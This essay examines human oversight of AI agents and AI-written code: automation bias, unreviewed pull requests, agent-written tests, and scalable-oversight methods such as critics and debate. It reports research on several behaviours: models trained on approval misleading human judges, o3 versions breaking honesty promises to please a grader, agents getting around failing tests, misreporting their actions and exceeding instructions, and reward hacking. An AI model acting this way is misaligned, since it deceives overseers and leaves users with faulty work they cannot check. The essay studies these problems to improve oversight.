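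The data did not record who had left, and this was stated in the instructions. Anyone who wanted to train a model therefore had to invent a substitute for that record. Suppose the agent counts employees as leavers if they work more than 50 hours a week and have few meetings with their manager. It then trains a model to predict who is a leaver from data that includes hours worked and meetings with the manager. The model scores over 90 per cent by learning the agent's rule, without learning anything about who actually leaves.

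The agent made this kind of mistake by default when given only the instructions. Fifteen participants submitted a notebook with a trained model, and 11 of the models had the flaw. None of those 11 participants noticed, including four whom Ma and colleagues classed as experts in data science. Only two of the 20 participants recognised or deliberately avoided the problem, and both were experts. The most visible clue was a suspiciously high score, which is also what someone hoping for a good result would like to see.

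Ma and colleagues rated each notebook for completeness and validity, tested how well its author understood it, and rated how much of the decision-making the author had left to the agent. People who delegated more produced more complete notebooks but understood them less. Both relationships were fairly strong, with correlations of 0.59 and 0.73, where 1 is a perfect match. Two designers completed everything the task asked for but answered none of the questions about their own work correctly, while one data scientist who answered all of them correctly had completed only an eighth of the notebook.

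The link with validity was weaker. People who explored the data and broke the task into steps scored 65 per cent for validity on average, and those who pasted in the instructions scored 51 per cent. With so few notebooks, this difference could easily be due to chance. The time limit also explains part of the conflict between finishing and understanding, since applicants for the job had several days.

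Experts averaged 51 per cent on the questions about their work, compared with 22 per cent for novices. The experts' notebooks were somewhat more valid and less complete than the novices'. Three of the eight experts still scored zero for understanding. One of them had given the job to three additional agents, chosen not to look at their intermediate work, and run out of time before reading the result.

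Participants who had said beforehand that they trusted AI with such tasks were more confident in their notebooks and more satisfied, but their notebooks were no more complete or valid. Trust was also correlated with understanding, but this may reflect expertise, since experts in this group tended to trust the agent more. A client therefore learns little about the quality of a piece of work from the confidence of the person who supervised the agent.

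Another part of the session suggests what kind of error people overlook. Participants working without AI reviewed a flawed analysis, and most noticed mistakes they could see from the text alone, such as a decision to leave out everyone who had not adopted the tool under study. But the analysis also reported correlations of around −0.005, practically zero, and then explained what a negative correlation would mean. Nobody pointed out that there was no effect to explain. To catch this, they had to compare a sentence with the number it described, and the sentence seemed fine by itself.

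### When it pays not to check

Some of the novices in that study may have behaved sensibly from their own point of view. In *Delegation and Verification under AI*, Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) use a mathematical model to show that workers can have good reasons to delegate too much, even without automation bias.

Suppose, using some of their example values, that a worker gets a task right 75 per cent of the time and an AI system gets it right 65 per cent of the time. A success is worth 8 points to her, a failure costs her 6, and doing the task by hand takes effort worth 3. If she does it herself, she can expect

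0.75 × 8 − 0.25 × 6 − 3 = 1.5 points.

If she gives it to the AI system and never looks at the result, she can expect

0.65 × 8 − 0.35 × 6 = 3.1 points.

She is better off delegating, although her employer now gets more failures. Whether she should also check the work depends on how good she is at spotting errors. If she hardly ever recognises one, checking takes more effort than it is worth to her, and the success rate stays at 65 per cent. If she is good at it, her best choice in this example is to check carefully enough to catch 56 per cent of the errors and redo those tasks. That raises the success rate to about 80 per cent, which is higher than she or the AI system could achieve alone.

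An employer who gives both workers the same tool may therefore get better work from one and worse work from the other. Telling the weaker checker to be more careful won't help much, because she isn't good at checking. The employer would have to teach her to recognise errors, give the checking to somebody else or ask her to do the task by hand. The model leaves out much of real life, including professional pride, but it gives a reason to choose supervisors for their ability to find errors as well as their ability to do the work.

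### Watching an agent's steps

Many agents display a record of their steps so that users can follow the work. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues at Microsoft tested whether such records help people find errors. They ran three studies with a web-browsing agent, each with 12 employees of a large technology company.

In one study, people asked an AI agent how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six cases the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it, and only three of the users noticed. Participants complained that the agent's record of its actions was long and repetitive, and it could also be wrong. One person read that the agent had added three items to a food order and believed it, but the browser showed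 only two.

The researchers then tried shorter summaries. When the agent's answer was wrong, people recognised this in 39 per cent of cases with a flowchart of its steps, 52 per cent with a short text linked to evidence, and 65 per cent with a list of what the answer had to satisfy and what the agent had assumed. The tasks differed between the three formats, so some of the gap may come from their difficulty. But participants' comments suggest that the flowchart did badly because several of them accepted a wrong answer when the steps looked reasonable. A plan to visit the official website, find the prices and add them up is sensible, but it doesn't show whether the agent read the right price.

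For the last study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built a display around the list of requirements and assumptions, each linked to the relevant step. People judged 37 of 48 answers correctly with the new display and 35 of 48 with the ordinary record. The improvement came entirely from better judgments of correct answers. Judging from the published averages, participants accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either display. When they caught an error, they took about 230 seconds with the new display and 271 with the ordinary record. When they missed one, they were more confident with the new display (4.8 on a scale of 1 to 7, compared with 3.6).

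The green ticks beside the requirements may have added to this confidence. The researchers made them by hand from the agent's account of its work, so a step that the agent wrongly reported as complete also got a tick. A car owner faces the same problem when relying on a checklist that the mechanic filled in.

The kinds of failure that experienced users of AI agents consider most severe are also those they consider hardest to notice. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026, *Babysitting AI Agents*) sorted complaints about agents from Reddit into 23 kinds of failure, such as exceeding the user's instructions or misreporting what the agent had done, and asked 73 experienced users to rate how severe and how hard to notice each one was. Users who had experienced a kind of failure rated it easier to notice than those who had not. Experience may have taught them what to look for, but some of the others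 may have had the same failure without noticing it.

### Remedies that researchers have tested

Adding a second supervisor did not help in a later flight experiment by Skitka and her colleagues (2000). When the computer aid failed to announce an event, pairs missed it about as often as people working alone, and they followed the aid's wrong advice about as often. Training people to recognise automation bias reduced the number who followed wrong advice but did not reduce missed events. In another experiment that year, the team told some participants that they would have to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. These participants made fewer errors of both kinds.

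Practice on artificial cases can counteract the effect of rarity. In 2007 Wolfe and colleagues interrupted their luggage task with short bursts in which tools were common and searchers learned immediately whether they were right. Afterwards the searchers missed fewer of the rare tools. A company could similarly give its payroll reviewer an occasional batch with many planted errors and show her which ones she missed. She should know that the errors were planted, since Bainbridge warned that raising the machine's own failure rate would make operators distrust it.

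Bainbridge also suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short time in each shift or, failing that, having them practise on a simulator. She pointed out that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on training, because they give people the least practice. A company is likely to find that spending hard to justify while everything is going well. The colonoscopy studies do not show how much regular work without AI would help, since the Polish doctors were still doing a good deal of it when their detection rate fell.

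Asking the agent to check its own work takes much less effort. One person in Ma and colleagues' study had agents criticise each other, and another asked whether the notebook met all the requirements. Both ended up with complete notebooks, and neither discovered that the model was predicting its own rule. Two cases prove little, but checking work against a list of requirements won't reveal an error the list doesn't cover.

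A more demanding approach is to make people think before they see the machine's answer. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested several ways of doing this with 199 people, who chose healthier ingredients for meals with advice from a simulated AI. Some had to make their own choice first, some had to wait for the advice, and some saw it only if they asked. People were less likely to accept wrong advice under these designs than when they were simply shown the advice and an explanation, though they still accepted a good deal of it. The designs that worked best were the ones participants liked least, which gives a provider competing for users a reason to leave them out.

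## Can software be trusted when no person has read its code?

Software used to have at least one human reader, the programmer who wrote it, but code written by an AI agent may have none if the agent's supervisor looks only at the results. *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (2026) cites an estimate that by the end of 2024, AI wrote 29 to 30 per cent of the Python functions from American contributors to GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. By 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were each reporting that AI wrote at least 75 per cent of their new code, according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026).

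Some people at these companies have largely stopped reading the code. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI: "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". Another OpenAI researcher, who writes as roon, said people were still reading the code one or one and a half model generations earlier.

Public projects offer a partial view of how common this is. Programmers usually propose a change as a pull request, which others can review before it becomes part of the project. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by AI agents on GitHub and found that 61 per cent had no recorded review. In projects that received pull requests from both agents and people, 29 per cent of the agents' and 35 per cent of the people's had no review, so the overall figure need not mean that people are more careless with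 agents' work. But when a person's change goes unreviewed, its author has presumably still understood it. Only humans took part in 25 per cent of the reviews of people's work, compared with 8 per cent of the reviews of agents' work.

Nobody knows the total amount of agent-written code, because many agents leave no trace. Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, searched more than 180 million code repositories for several kinds of trace. In one snapshot, a search for the account name of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, found 28,154 saved changes. Including the signatures it leaves in messages raised the count to 850,157.

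People who cannot program can now make software too, by describing it to an AI system. *From Prompting to Verification* (Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe, 2026) surveyed 162 people who make software this way, a third of whom had no programming background. Non-programmers, beginners and professionals had similar opinions of the quality of the code. The only respondents who said they never checked the code before use were non-programmers, while about 45 per cent of the professionals said they always checked it. Non-programmers therefore seem to know that the code may be faulty but are less able to do anything about it.

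### The case for leaving it unread

Programmers have always relied on work they haven't inspected. Someone who writes a web page depends on a browser, an operating system, a compiler, a chip and dozens of libraries (collections of ready-made code). Hardly anyone reads the machine instructions that a compiler produces. People who defend unread AI code say that requests to an AI are taking over the role of source code, and that the code it writes is becoming something people rarely read, like machine instructions.

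Reading code also catches fewer errors than outsiders might expect. Jacek Czerwonka, Michaela Greiler and Jack Tilford reported in *Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs* (2015) that only about 15 per cent of reviewers' comments at Microsoft pointed to a possible defect. A computer can run a program on a million inputs in the time a reviewer needs to read a few pages. Researchers exposed the excess emissions of Volkswagen's diesel cars by testing them on the road, without seeing the software.

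A developer in a study by Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, argued that the code can remain a black box if people take full responsibility for the tests and the tests capture exactly what the client wants. "There's no attachment that we have to the code," the developer said. When the client wants something new, people change the tests and the AI system writes the program again.

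This would be a sensible way to work if the tests were as good as the developer assumes. People could use the time they save by not reading the code to decide what the program should do, which clients are often better placed to judge.

### What a compiler has that a new program lacks

A compiler has a written standard to meet, so two engineers who disagree about a result can usually settle who is right. A request such as "let customers book a repair" doesn't specify whether two customers can have the same hour or what happens to a deposit when someone cancels. The agent has to decide, and the client may never learn that it did. One developer whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed had seen an agent make an important technical decision in one part of a project and, hours later, a different one in another part.

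Tests can remove some of this ambiguity, but they can't settle a case that nobody has thought of.

A compiler's output is also repeatable. The same version with the same settings normally turns the same source code into the same instructions, so an engineer can reproduce a bug and report it. An agent that receives the same request twice may write two different programs. The client can save the first program and keep using it, though, and it will behave as consistently as one that a person wrote. The difference matters more when she asks for a change. Developers told Dhanorkar and colleagues that they had to review everything again after each correction, since the agent might have altered other parts of the code. Rerunning all the old tests after every change catches some of these alterations, and keeping earlier versions lets the client undo them.

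A large number of users is harder to replace. In 1994 Thomas Nicely, a mathematics professor, noticed that Intel's Pentium chip got some divisions slightly wrong. Intel eventually offered replacements to all owners and set aside $475 million to cover the cost. Millions of people who would never have found the error benefited from one unusually careful user. A program that an agent writes for one shop has no users elsewhere to find its bugs.

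Reusing existing software restores much of this protection. The agent can use an established payment service and a well-known login library, so that only the code connecting them is new. That code can still be wrong. For example, it might publish an encryption key, and then even a good encryption library would not protect the data.

Monitoring can do part of what other users do by recording crashes or raising an alarm when the number of bookings suddenly drops. But someone has to decide in advance what counts as abnormal. If the program has charged every customer one euro too little since the first day, the totals will look normal.

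The comparison with compilers therefore works well for reused parts and for behaviour that somebody can state and test, but it is weakest when the agent has to interpret a vague request.

### Twice the output and no more reverts

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on what happens when a whole company works this way. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set a goal of doubling pull requests per engineer within a year. The study uses records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

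The company reached its goal, with the average developer going from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. He and colleagues compared developers before and after they started using AI, and with coworkers whose AI use had not changed, and estimated that AI multiplied the number of pull requests by between 1.5 and 2.09. The median pull request also grew from 35 to 61 lines, so the increase did not come from splitting the same work into smaller pieces.

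Reviewers could not keep up with the number of pull requests, which tripled while the number of people reviewing them grew by only half. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share that an AI system reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. Human reviews also became less detailed, and the share of pull requests on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39 to 21 per cent.

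The share of code that is bad does not seem to have risen. A common sign of bad code is a revert, a change that undoes an earlier one. The number of reverts per developer rose, but more slowly than the number of pull requests, so reverts became a slightly smaller share of all pull requests. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature.

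This is good evidence that quality did not collapse. If half of the new code had broken the product within days, someone would have undone it. But a revert happens only when somebody notices a fault, traces it to a particular change and decides to undo that change instead of patching it. The rate can stay flat while the code gets worse, as these invented monthly figures show:

| | Before | After |
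|---|---|---|
| Changes | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Faulty changes | 40 | 160 |
| Faults that someone notices | 20 | 40 |
| Changes undone | 10 | 20 |
| Revert rate | 1% | 1% |
| Faults that nobody notices | 20 | 120 |

If the share of faulty changes doubled and the share of faults that people notice halved, perhaps because they read less of the code, the revert rate would stay the same. Nothing in the company's records suggests that this happened, but the revert rate alone can't rule it out. He and colleagues acknowledge that their measures miss undetected defects, service failures and code that will be hard to maintain. They call the company a near-best case for AI because it had generous budgets and many new projects. In repositories created before 2022, the gain in output was small and not statistically significant.

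### More code than finished software

For *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026), Demirer, Musolff and Yang followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub through three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone. Developers who adopted all three saved 180 per cent more changes and worked on 50 per cent more projects, but published only 30 per cent more releases (versions packaged for people to use).

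Demirer and colleagues think human work is the bottleneck. If people still have to review changes and decide what to release, writing code faster helps only until the code arrives faster than they can handle it. This gives companies a strong reason to stop reading code, since reading is one of the steps that delay the rest. The company that He and colleagues studied responded this way by moving reviews to AI systems.

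Careful review would also produce a gap between code and releases, so the gap doesn't show that the code is bad. Figures from four large software marketplaces are a little more worrying. The number of new applications rose overall, but their total use in their first three months did not, and a growing share found almost no users. Demirer and colleagues could not tell whether many of the applications were poor or people needed time to discover them. Their marketplace data also leave out software that businesses make for themselves, such as a shop's booking tool, which may be very useful.

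### Is AI-written code less secure or harder to maintain?

Unread code seems most dangerous when it comes to security, because an insecure program can work perfectly for every honest user. In *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (2025), Domenico Cotroneo, Cristina Improta and Pietro Liguori compared more than 500,000 Python and Java samples written by people and by three AI models. The models' code was simpler and more repetitive but contained more high-risk vulnerabilities, while the people's code had more problems that make software hard to maintain.

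*Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025) tested agents on about 200 features from real open-source projects. One agent, using Claude Sonnet 4, produced working code for 61 per cent of the tasks, but only 10.5 per cent of its solutions were secure. The result shows that whether a program works is a poor guide to whether it is secure. It doesn't show that agents are worse than people, because the researchers picked features that human programmers had originally built insecurely.

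Evidence about programs in use is patchier. In May 2025, Semafor reported on a scan of 1,645 web applications that people had made with Lovable, a service that builds applications from descriptions. In 170 of them, outsiders could access users' personal information. An employee of Replit, a competitor, helped carry out the scan, which included no matching sample of small applications written by human programmers.

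These studies all used models from 2025 or earlier. Newer models probably make fewer such mistakes, and they are also much better at finding them. Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* that its Mythos Preview model found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities in important software within weeks. An owner can benefit only if she, or somebody acting for her, asks a model to look for vulnerabilities.

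The studies of maintainability disagree. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2026), which Hao He also led, compared open-source projects that had adopted Cursor, an AI code editor, with similar projects that had not. The adopters wrote code much faster for about two months. Warnings from automatic code checkers rose by about 30 per cent and code complexity by about 40 per cent, and these increases lasted. The extra complexity was associated with slower work later.

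*Echoes of AI*, by contrast, reports an experiment by Markus Borg and colleagues with 151 people, nearly all of them professional developers. Some added a feature to a web application with AI help and some without it. Other developers then extended the results by hand, without knowing whether AI had been used. They were about equally fast and produced code of similar quality whether or not it had. This result and the Cursor findings can both be true. Developers in the experiment worked with an assistant on one short task, while the Cursor projects accumulated code for months. Adding code that nobody has read may do little harm once but make a program impossible to understand after a hundred additions.

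### What reviewers do instead of reading

Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers worked. The developers put a lot of effort into preparation: they restricted what the AI agent could do, settled on a plan with it and split the work into small pieces. They rarely watched the agent work.

When the work came back, they often checked something other than the code:

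- They treated the agent's plan as an accurate record of what it had done.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed summaries, lists of functions or diagrams for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent on subjects they didn't know, which is a form of automation bias.

One developer released a feature written in Go, a programming language he had not known a month earlier. He had read every line, and the code "looked legit" to him. Another developer gave the same task to two AI agents and felt safer when they agreed, although both agents may make the same mistake.

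Developers read the agents' code more closely when more was at stake. One let agents "run wild" on a prototype for a demonstration. Another approved every line of code that belonged to a larger system, because colleagues would ask in meetings exactly how it worked.

Reading an agent's code can take longer than reading one's own, which one developer compared to the difficulty of reading other people's handwriting. Someone who writes a program knows which alternatives she rejected and why an odd-looking line is there, but a reader has to work this out from the code. One developer who wanted to change something as small as a font size spent "quite a bit of time" finding out how the agent had arranged the code.

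Other studies differ on whether AI-written code needs more rounds of review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) reports that Zhong and colleagues analysed 278,790 review conversations and found that people went through 11.8 per cent more rounds for AI-written code than for human-written code. At He and colleagues' company, the number of rounds did not differ, but AI-written changes took about 20 per cent longer to get from the first human review to approval.

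In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79 per cent of developers said they had used AI to understand a pull request or guide their review. Reviewers also seem to set higher standards than they follow. The 239 practitioners in *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) said they gave more weight to their own reasoning than to tests before approving AI-written code, but the developers in the interviews often relied on the tests to decide, perhaps because they were describing what they do on a working day.

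### When the agent marks its own work

The case for trusting code that no one has read depends on tests, and the AI agent that wrote the code often writes the tests too. Suppose a bicycle shop's repairs take 90 minutes, but the agent assumes they take an hour. It writes a program that lets customers book the same mechanic at ten and at eleven. It then writes a test that makes both bookings and expects both to succeed. The test passes, and the report to the client shows no failures. The test shows only that the program does what the agent thought the client wanted.

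Such tests can catch slips, such as a program that crashes when a customer's name contains an apostrophe, but they rarely catch misunderstandings, because the code and the tests share them. A second model that writes the tests from the original request, without seeing the code, can catch some of these misunderstandings, but not if the request never mentioned the 90 minutes.

Programmers can also test the tests. In mutation testing, a tool makes small changes to the program, such as replacing "less than" with "less than or equal to", and checks whether any test fails. If none does, the tests are too weak to detect that change. But this method can't identify a test that expects the wrong result. The test for ten and eleven o'clock would score well, because it would fail if someone corrected the program.

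An agent may also take shortcuts. Bodkin and colleagues cite research on agents that left work incomplete or got around failing tests without fixing the code. The client can guard against this by keeping a few tests that the agent cannot see or edit. She should write down the expected results before she sees what the program does, or she may be tempted to accept whatever it produces.

### A booking tool for a shop

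The owner of the bicycle shop can't program. She has two mechanics and wants customers to book repairs online and pay a 20-euro deposit. An agent could probably build this faster than she could test it. *Vibe Coding with Google AI Studio Case Study* (Mancas and Mancas, 2026) describes a Romanian teacher with no programming background who had an AI system build an application for managing school trips. The build took about seven minutes, and she and an expert co-author spent more than 24 hours testing it.

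The system reported that it had met all the requirements. But a list that should have shown only pupils who had not paid on time showed everyone who had signed up. The teacher had also explained that identifying a pupil takes both a name and a date of birth, but the list left out the dates of birth. This omission would cause a problem only when two pupils with the same name went on the same trip.

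The shop owner is well placed to find faults like these because she knows her opening hours, her prices and how long a repair takes. *Computer Science Achievement and Writing Skills Predict Vibe Coding Proficiency* (2026) points out that people can often judge a visual application by using it. If the owner spends an afternoon booking, cancelling and rebooking as her most awkward customers would, she will probably find most of the mistakes that take knowledge of the shop to spot.

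| Fault | How it comes to light | What limits the damage |
|---|---|---|
| The page offers appointments on Sundays | The owner sees it at once | She corrects it before opening |
| A 90-minute repair takes up only an hour | She books two repairs in a row | A mechanic works late once |
| Cancelled bookings keep the deposit | She cancels one and checks the payment | She compares payments with bookings each month |
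| Two customers get the last appointment | A programmer looks for a rule in the database | She apologises and offers another time |
| Strangers can read customers' details | A security tester tries to get in | The tool stores little and deletes it soon |
| The backup doesn't work | Someone restores it on another computer | She has a printed list of the coming week |

The double booking shows why some faults need an outside check. The program looks up whether ten o'clock is free and then records the booking. If two customers press the button at almost the same moment, the program may look up the time for both before recording either booking, find it free both times and accept both. The owner could test this with a friend and two phones. But if the gap between looking up and recording lasts 20 milliseconds, and each person presses at a random moment within the same half-second, they will expose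 the fault in only about 8 per cent of attempts.

A programmer can guard against double bookings without reading most of the code. A database can enforce a rule that no mechanic may have two bookings at the same time, and it will then reject the second booking whatever the rest of the program does. Checking that the rule exists and covers overlapping repairs may take a few minutes.

The customers' details need a different kind of check. A booking might have its own web page, with an address that ends in 1041. If a customer can change this to 1042 and see somebody else's name and telephone number, the program isn't checking who is allowed to see each booking. The owner can test this herself once she has heard of it, but she won't have heard of most of the other ways to get at the details. A few hours of a security tester's time would therefore be better value than another week of her own testing.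 An AI system could do a first search for such flaws cheaply, but she couldn't tell what it had missed.

Some faults will survive all this, so she should also limit the damage they can do. If an established payment company handles the deposits, the tool never needs to handle card numbers. If the shop takes 100 bookings a month, a leak after three years exposes 3,600 bookings if the tool keeps every record, but about 100 if it deletes them after a month. A printed list of next week's appointments lets the mechanics keep working when the tool fails, and a limit on automatic refunds stops a bug from emptying the account overnight.

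With these precautions, she can reasonably use a program that nobody has read. The decision would be different if the tool held medical records, or if the shop could not open without it. It may also change when she asks the agent to add gift vouchers six months later. She can rerun her own tests in an afternoon, but the security tester examined only the old version. If the agent changed how the tool handles payments or logins, she needs another security test.

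## Can AI help people check work they could not judge alone?

The owner of the bicycle shop could ask a second AI system to look for flaws in her booking tool and explain them. Researchers use the term scalable oversight for methods meant to let people supervise AI work they could not reliably judge alone. AI developers need such methods too, because they train models on judgements of the models' work, and a model can learn to exploit any mistake the judges keep making.

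### What training on approval does to the judges

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied how training a model for human approval affects the people who judge its work, in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained one small model to answer questions about long passages, using scores from another model that had learned to predict human ratings. They trained a second small model to write short programs and rewarded it when its program passed the two simplest tests available, because people who judged programs in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

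Then 35 experienced readers and 10 programming students judged the models' work before and after this training, without knowing which was which. They had three minutes for each answer and ten for each program. The table shows the share of wrong answers they accepted.

| Task and source of the training signal | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Passages, ratings of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
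| Passages, general ratings of chatbots | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The evaluators approved more of the work, but it was correct hardly more often than before. Carelessness doesn't explain the extra approvals, since the students spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests for them. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded the models for being right, the models improved and their wrong answers misled people far less often. Today's models are much larger, so the size of the effect may have changed.

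*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) examines whether a model learns to aim at pleasing its grader, the automated process that scores its work during training, or at doing what its developers want. Both aims produce the same behavior as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. To tell them apart, Højmark and colleagues trained copies of a model on invented documents. Some copies read that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and others read the reverse. Each copy then had to choose between keeping a promise to be honest and finishing a coding task.

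They did this with early and late versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. The early version broke its promise 40 per cent of the time when it had read that the grader rewards finishing, and 24 per cent when it had read that the grader rewards honesty. For the late version, the figures were 87 and 9 per cent. Later versions also sided more with the grader on questions of coding style, though the trend was stronger in some tests than in others. These results come from one training run, and OpenAI trains its models further before releasing them. But if a model has learned to follow its grader, its good behaviour depends on how well the grader judges.

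### Testing a method on people who don't know the answers

To find out whether a method helps people judge, researchers have to know the right answers while the people using the method do not. Ajeya Cotra, an AI safety researcher, proposed a way to arrange this in 2021 and called it sandwiching. The researchers choose a task at which the model is better than ordinary people but worse than experts. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, describe the procedure:

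1. Non-experts use the method to get the best work they can out of the model. They may not consult experts or anything experts have written.
2. They stop when they are confident that the work is good.
3. Experts score the result.
4. The researchers improve the method and start again.

A test of whether AI can help might ask people without medical training to get sound medical advice from a model, and then have doctors score the advice. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies the same kind of test to clients who want software but can neither fully specify nor check it. The model writes a document describing what the software should do, and an independent expert evaluates the document.

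Bowman and colleagues tested a very simple method, in which people talked to a chatbot before answering exam and reading questions. Participants scored about 10 percentage points higher than the chatbot alone, and up to 36 points higher than they did by themselves.

This need not mean they had learned to judge the chatbot's answers. Suppose a chatbot gets 70 per cent of questions right, and a person knows the answers to 30 per cent of them. If she answers those herself and copies the chatbot on the rest, she will get 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7, or 79 per cent, without checking any of its answers. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed the data and found signs of this strategy. On questions of fact, people who continued the conversation beyond one exchange were less likely to be right. The strategy will stop helping as models become able to answer nearly every question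 their users can.

Recchia and colleagues asked 192 people questions that few of them could answer alone, and gave them a model that was right 75 per cent of the time. Half of them first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. This helped when the model was wrong but gave no overall advantage. In a second study, people researched the model's answers online and became more confident in them, even the wrong ones.

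### Critics that point out flaws

An AI critic reads a piece of work and lists the problems it finds. A good criticism can give a client who couldn't judge the work alone something specific she can check. For example, if a critic tells the shop owner that changing a booking's web address might reveal another customer's details, she can try it herself.

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) reported the first evidence that help from AI lets people assess AI-written code more thoroughly. OpenAI has since put an AI critic into daily use. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the critic reviews every pull request at the company and more than 100,000 a day from outside. The critic can search the whole project and run the code, which helped it find more serious problems and raise fewer false alarms. When it comments on a change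 at OpenAI, the programmer alters the code 52.7 per cent of the time.

The critic doesn't report everything it suspects. Trębacz and colleagues wanted a comment to appear only if its expected benefit was positive:

(chance it is right × cost of the bug) − cost of checking the comment − (chance it is wrong × cost of a false alarm)

Suppose missing a bug would mean an hour of extra work later, checking a comment takes five minutes, and a false alarm wastes another ten. A comment is then worth making if it is more than about 21 per cent likely to be right. If the bug would mean 100 hours of extra work, a chance of 1 in 400 is enough. A critic set up for ordinary bugs will therefore omit some warnings that the shop owner would want, such as one about a small chance that the tool exposes her customers' details. Trębacz and colleagues warn against treating a review without comments as a guarantee.

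In a newer experiment, AI reviewers accepted many faulty code changes. For *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) had three current Claude models review 90 changes that AI agents had made to Django, a widely used framework for building websites. All the changes had passed a benchmark's usual tests, but stricter tests and a further check of the results showed that 55 were wrong. The strongest model, Opus 5.5, accepted 67 per cent of the wrong changes at low effort and 45 per cent at high effort. The two smaller models accepted about half of them at high effort.

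For 32 of the 55 wrong changes, it is debatable whether the original request required what the stricter test checked, so the reviewers may have done better than these figures indicate. False alarms were rare, occurring in 27 of 315 reviews of correct changes. Shen and colleagues count about one in six Django changes that pass the usual tests as wrong. At the error rates in the experiment, about 9 per cent of the changes accepted by Opus 5.5 at high effort would be wrong. Its reviews cost about nine cents each on average, which is good value, but a client who cannot risk a mistake needs another check as well.

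### Debate before a weaker judge

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two AI systems argue for opposite answers while a person or a weaker model decides which is right. They hoped that a lie would be harder to defend than to refute. If one model argues that a payroll program is correct and the other points to a nurse's payslip for the night of 31 March as an error, the client only has to check that payslip.

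In early experiments, debate helped when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not see, because they could quote the relevant lines. When the judge could see everything, debate often helped little.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent test with people. The researchers wrote pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten little-known scientific and technical developments, and arranged for about half of the human judges to start with a mistaken belief about the subject. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then debated, each arguing for one statement in three short turns. The judges chose the true statement 41.3 per cent of the time before reading a debate and 57.6 per cent afterwards. When a single model argued for one of the statements, accuracy did not improve (51.3 per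 cent before and 48.8 after).

Debate moved people towards the truth, but they were still wrong more than 40 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Combining several people's judgements in a weighted vote raised accuracy to 65.3 per cent. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 79.0, a drop that could be due to chance.

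In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested five pairs of models on programming problems and logic puzzles. In each pair, the stronger model proposed an answer and also played a critic that could agree or disagree with it, and the weaker model judged whether the answer was right. In three pairs, the critic made the judge clearly better at telling right answers from wrong ones, mainly because the judge accepted fewer wrong ones. In the other two, the critic made no difference.

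In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the criticism without testing it. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but the finding suggests testing a critic on work with known faults before relying on it. Elasky and colleagues also found that a single independent criticism gave most of the benefit and cost less, while further rounds of argument added nothing measurable.

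Debate may be more valuable in training, where a model has many chances to learn its judge's weaknesses. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Google model on competition mathematics, with a weaker model as the judge. One copy of the model wrote a solution and another criticised it. The judge voted eight times. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's was the remaining share. Neither reward was based on the true answers.

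Without a critic, the solver's accuracy peaked at 72.6 per cent and then fell, while the judge's approval kept rising. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent and stayed high. Accuracy reached 77.3 per cent when the solver was trained on the true answers, so the critic closed about 45 per cent of the gap between training without a critic and training on the true answers. The stability matters more than the two extra points, because a developer without the true answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

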